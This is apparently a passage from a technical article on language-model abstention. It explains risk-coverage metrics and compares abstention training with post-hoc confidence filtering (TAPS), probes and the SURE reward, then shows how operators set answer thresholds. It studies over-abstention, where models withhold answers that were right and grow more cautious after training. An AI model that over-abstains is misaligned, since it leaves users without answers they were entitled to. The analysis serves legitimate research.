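| Answers shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
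| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If every question is answerable, coverage equals the attempt rate, and risk is one minus accuracy when attempted. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. Showing three answers avoids all errors but withholds three right answers, while showing six includes one error and withholds one right answer.

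The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises all the possible thresholds. For N answers it is

AURC = (1/N) × (sum of the risks at 1, 2, ..., N answers shown)

which is the average of the bottom row, about 0.19. Lower is better. A random order would give 0.40 on average, the model's overall error rate. A perfect order, with all six right answers first, would give 0.11.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs, and the right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect order would give 1.

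AURC can improve while AUROC gets worse. If the model learns the answer to the ninth question but its confidence stays the same, AURC improves from 0.19 to 0.17, but AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.71 because the new right answer has lower confidence than two wrong ones.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with filtering its answers afterwards. The study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Every question had an answer, so the false abstention rate is one minus coverage.

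A fair comparison needs equal coverage, since any model can lower its risk by answering less. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the coverage of each trained model and set the filter's threshold to match it. They then split the change in errors into two parts:

errors left = original errors − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

The original Qwen2.5 7B got about 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong. After training with TruthRL's three-valued reward, it declined 273 questions, of which it had originally got 235 wrong and 38 right. Training also corrected a net 45 answers, which left 118 errors among 727 answers, a risk of 16.2%. A filter on the original model's answers also withheld 273, of which 237 were wrong and 36 were right, a slightly better selection than the trained model's. But the filter couldn't correct any answers, so its risk was higher, at 22.1%.

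The filter in this example used semantic entropy. It sampled ten more answers to the question, grouped them by meaning and calculated −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero and confidence is highest. The table compares several ways of deciding which answers to withhold, with results averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random choice comes from the models' average error rate.

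| Basis for withholding an answer | Share of withheld answers that had been right |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 45% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 41% |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 25% |
| Semantic entropy | 15% |
| TruthRL's trained abstention | 16% |

These shares measure over-abstention in the strict sense. Token probability was barely better than chance, while semantic entropy was as selective as abstention training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

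Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a method they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). It has two steps:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
2. Use a separate confidence estimate to decide which of its answers to show.

The best estimate overall came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Training the probe requires answers labelled right or wrong, but running it adds very little computation. The next table compares average risk at equal coverage.

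| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 for abstaining | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. Its risk averaged only 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that lead came from Qwen3, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average. The two methods are better seen as about equally good at a given coverage, with TAPS easier to adjust.

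### When better answers come with worse confidence

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine combinations. AURC improved in 28 of the 36 configurations (four confidence estimates for each combination). AUROC got worse in many of these, as in the ten-answer example.

The damage was worst for Llama, where every estimate except the probe often lost substantial AUROC, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe held up better, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the model after training. Semantic entropy also failed badly in one case with Qwen2.5. When only the most confident 15% of answers to Natural Questions were shown, risk rose from 19.8% before accuracy training to 36.9% after it. The training may have made the model repeat the same wrong answer across samples, which would count as confidence under semantic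 entropy.

### Changing the threshold after training

With TAPS, an operator who finds the system too cautious can lower the threshold without retraining the model. Abstention training offers less control than the break-even formula suggests. Wei and colleagues changed how often their model declined by changing the reward for abstaining, but Zhang and colleagues found that the same three rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered 38.2% of the questions with a reward of −0.5 and 45.5% with +0.5, whereas the formula predicts fewer answers with the higher reward.

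The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain part of this. In a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so an abstention gets the same advantage whether it earns −0.9 or +0.5. Qwen2.5's behavior is consistent with this. It answered nearly everything when an abstention earned −1, the same as an error, but far less at −0.9, and raising the reward further made little difference.

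A filter can't fix a model that already over-abstains, because when the model declines a question, the filter has no answer to show. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL model, the probe could only reduce coverage further. An operator who wants to recover withheld answers therefore needs a model, or at least a prompt, that produces an answer every time.

The experiments don't show how well TAPS handles unanswerable questions. They also cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained separately for each question set. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares abstention training with a confidence filter on Qwen3-14B and cautions that existing evidence doesn't determine which will work better for a particular model and computing budget.

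### Confidence before the answer

A model can also estimate its confidence before it answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, added a small output layer that predicts from the question the chance of a right answer. They trained this layer and some added weights but left the original model unchanged, so its answers stay the same.

Labeling answers as right or wrong takes a lot of work, so Ni and colleagues started with agreement between answers. They sampled 20 answers to each of more than 560,000 questions and trained the new layer to predict how many would agree with the model's main answer. They then adjusted the layer using only 1,000 questions with known answers. Agreement is a useful start but can mislead, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

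For Qwen2.5 7B, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the sources used in training. Agreement among 20 samples gave 0.74, and a layer trained only on the 1,000 labelled questions gave 0.73. Training on labels for all 560,000 questions gave only 0.86. But the gain depended on the test. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts, AUROC was 0.82 with the new method and 0.55 with agreement alone. On TriviaQA, agreement alone was slightly better, with 0.90 against 0.88 for the new method.

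Ni and colleagues also used the confidence scores to predict whether each answer would be right. They chose the threshold that gave the most correct predictions on 20% of each test set, then tested it on the rest. This treats withholding a right answer as being as bad as giving a wrong one, so the break-even point for answering is a 50% chance of being right. They report AUROC and the share of correct predictions, but neither measures the false abstention rate.

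### Monitoring and shortening the reasoning

Reasoning models often answer a problem even after detecting that it lacks information. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect unanswerable questions from the model's internal activity. The probe checks each segment of the reasoning, and if it predicts that the question is unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction to stop making assumptions and reply "I don't know" if anything necessary is missing. The system can also end the reasoning early.

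Liu and colleagues tested five models on SUM, a set of maths problems with 284 answerable and 284 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
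| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

On UMWP, an easier set of maths problems, the same models declined 7 to 30 points more of the unanswerable questions, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The inserted instruction was important, because when R1-Distill-Llama could stop early without it, the model invented answers to 33.4% of the unanswerable SUM questions, up from 27.8% with no intervention.

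These models initially abstained too little, so the small losses of accuracy don't show that the method corrects over-abstention. New abstentions can also leave accuracy unchanged. R1-Distill-Llama already failed to answer 38% of the answerable SUM questions correctly, and it could have declined that 38% without losing accuracy.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their reward, called SURE, is

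0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If a model notices the gap in sentence 5, correctly abstains and stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 20 before abstaining, it earns about 0.63. When the reasoning mentions no missing information, the penalty is zero. The reward may therefore also discourage unfounded doubts about answerable questions, since a model that raises one and then solves the problem earns less than a model that solves it directly.

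Across four models, abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A simple penalty for long reasoning lowered that accuracy by 0.09. These models also answered too many unanswerable questions to begin with.

The average hides a possible problem with longer training. On grade-school maths, Qwen3-4B answered 95.4% of answerable questions correctly after 20 training steps but only 76.2% after 200, and its recall fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Between steps 100 and 200, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 72.9%, while its recall rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Much of the lost accuracy could be due to new abstentions, especially since about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, but it could also be due to wrong answers.

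Tsvilodub and colleagues report over-abstention directly in one comparison on 1,000 questions. The rate was 18.4% for Qwen3-4B trained with their method, SURE, and 33.3% for the same base model with Liu and colleagues' probe. The probe also failed to improve abstention accuracy, which was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for the original model and 83.4% for SURE. SURE was clearly better on this test, but the paper doesn't give the original model's over-abstention rate, so we can't tell whether SURE reduced over-abstention or only caused less of it than the probe did.

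### Hedged, partial and clarifying replies

When a model is unsure, it can give its best guess with a warning, supply the part it knows, or ask what the user meant, instead of giving a definite answer or saying "I don't know". Most scoring methods make little allowance for such replies.

Zhang and colleagues gave their judge examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia" alone counted as wrong. "Malia" with an admission that the model wasn't sure of the other name counted as an abstention, as did asking which Obama the user meant. A reply that offered several possible pairs of names was wrong even if one pair was correct, and a correct answer could not hedge. A different model judged answers during training but followed the same instructions, so a partial answer with an honest warning earned no more than "I don't know".

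Other judges define abstention differently. The AbstentionBench instructions, which Tsvilodub and colleagues reused with small changes, can count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention. The judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts making assumptions as abstention. Under that rule, "Assuming you mean the UK, ..." could count as declining to name the prime minister. Becoming more candid can therefore raise a model's false abstention rate, even if its answers are just as useful.

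In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues counted every answer followed by "I am unsure" as an abstention, which put average coverage at only 43%. But users would still have seen an answer, with a warning attached, in the other 57% of cases.

In theory, a warning makes an answer worth giving at lower confidence, because a user who checks the answer suffers less if it's wrong. If a warning cuts the penalty for an error from 3 points to 0.5, the break-even confidence falls from 75% to 33%. This works only if users heed the warning, and they may stop doing so if the model hedges every answer.

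There is little evidence that these replies help people in practice. Zhai and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 to explain what was missing from a question. Liu and colleagues' method raised the share of unanswerable SUM questions for which Qwen3-14B correctly explained the defect from 48.2% to 69.0%. Both studies compared the explanations with reference answers. A more useful test would measure how often people reach the right answer, and how long they take, after receiving hedged answers, clarifying questions or plain abstentions.

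### Choosing a threshold

An operator first has to decide how many right answers are worth one error. The results for TAPS with a probe on Qwen2.5 7B show how this choice affects the threshold. The table gives outcomes per 1,000 TriviaQA questions at three levels of coverage, with scores under penalties of 1, 3 or 9 points per error.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 3 | Score, cost 9 |
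|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% | 449 | 37 | 412 | 338 | 116 |
| 56.0% | 505 | 55 | 450 | 340 | 10 |
| 72.7% | 599 | 128 | 471 | 215 | −553 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the highest of the three coverages is best, because about 56% of the answers added between the last two rows are right, above the break-even of 50%. At a penalty of 9, the lowest coverage is best, and at 3 the first two are almost equal. The 48.6% setting abstains too often for a user who can easily check an answer, but not for one who would act on it without checking.

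All of these questions had answers. In practice, some won't, and any definite answer to those is an error. The operator should therefore show an answer only if

a × p > c / (1 + c)

where c is the cost of an error, p is the chance that the answer is right if the question is answerable, and a is the chance that a question with this confidence score is answerable.

Suppose a certain score means an 80% chance of being right on answerable questions, and it appears on 20% of answerable questions and 5% of unanswerable ones. If one question in ten is unanswerable, then out of 1,000 questions, 180 answerable and 5 unanswerable ones get this score. About 144 of those 185 answers are right, or 78%, so with an error penalty of 3 the system should show them. If three questions in ten are unanswerable, 140 answerable and 15 unanswerable ones get the score. Only 112 of those 155 answers are right, or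 72%, so the system should withhold them.

An operator can choose the confidence threshold below which a model abstains by testing the model on questions from real use. The model answers every question, and the operator labels each answer right or wrong, counting any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. The operator then sorts the answers by confidence to find the threshold with the highest score, counts the right answers it would withhold, and checks the result on a second set of questions. The operator needs to repeat this whenever the share of unanswerable questions changes, and after retraining the model, since training can change what a confidence score means.
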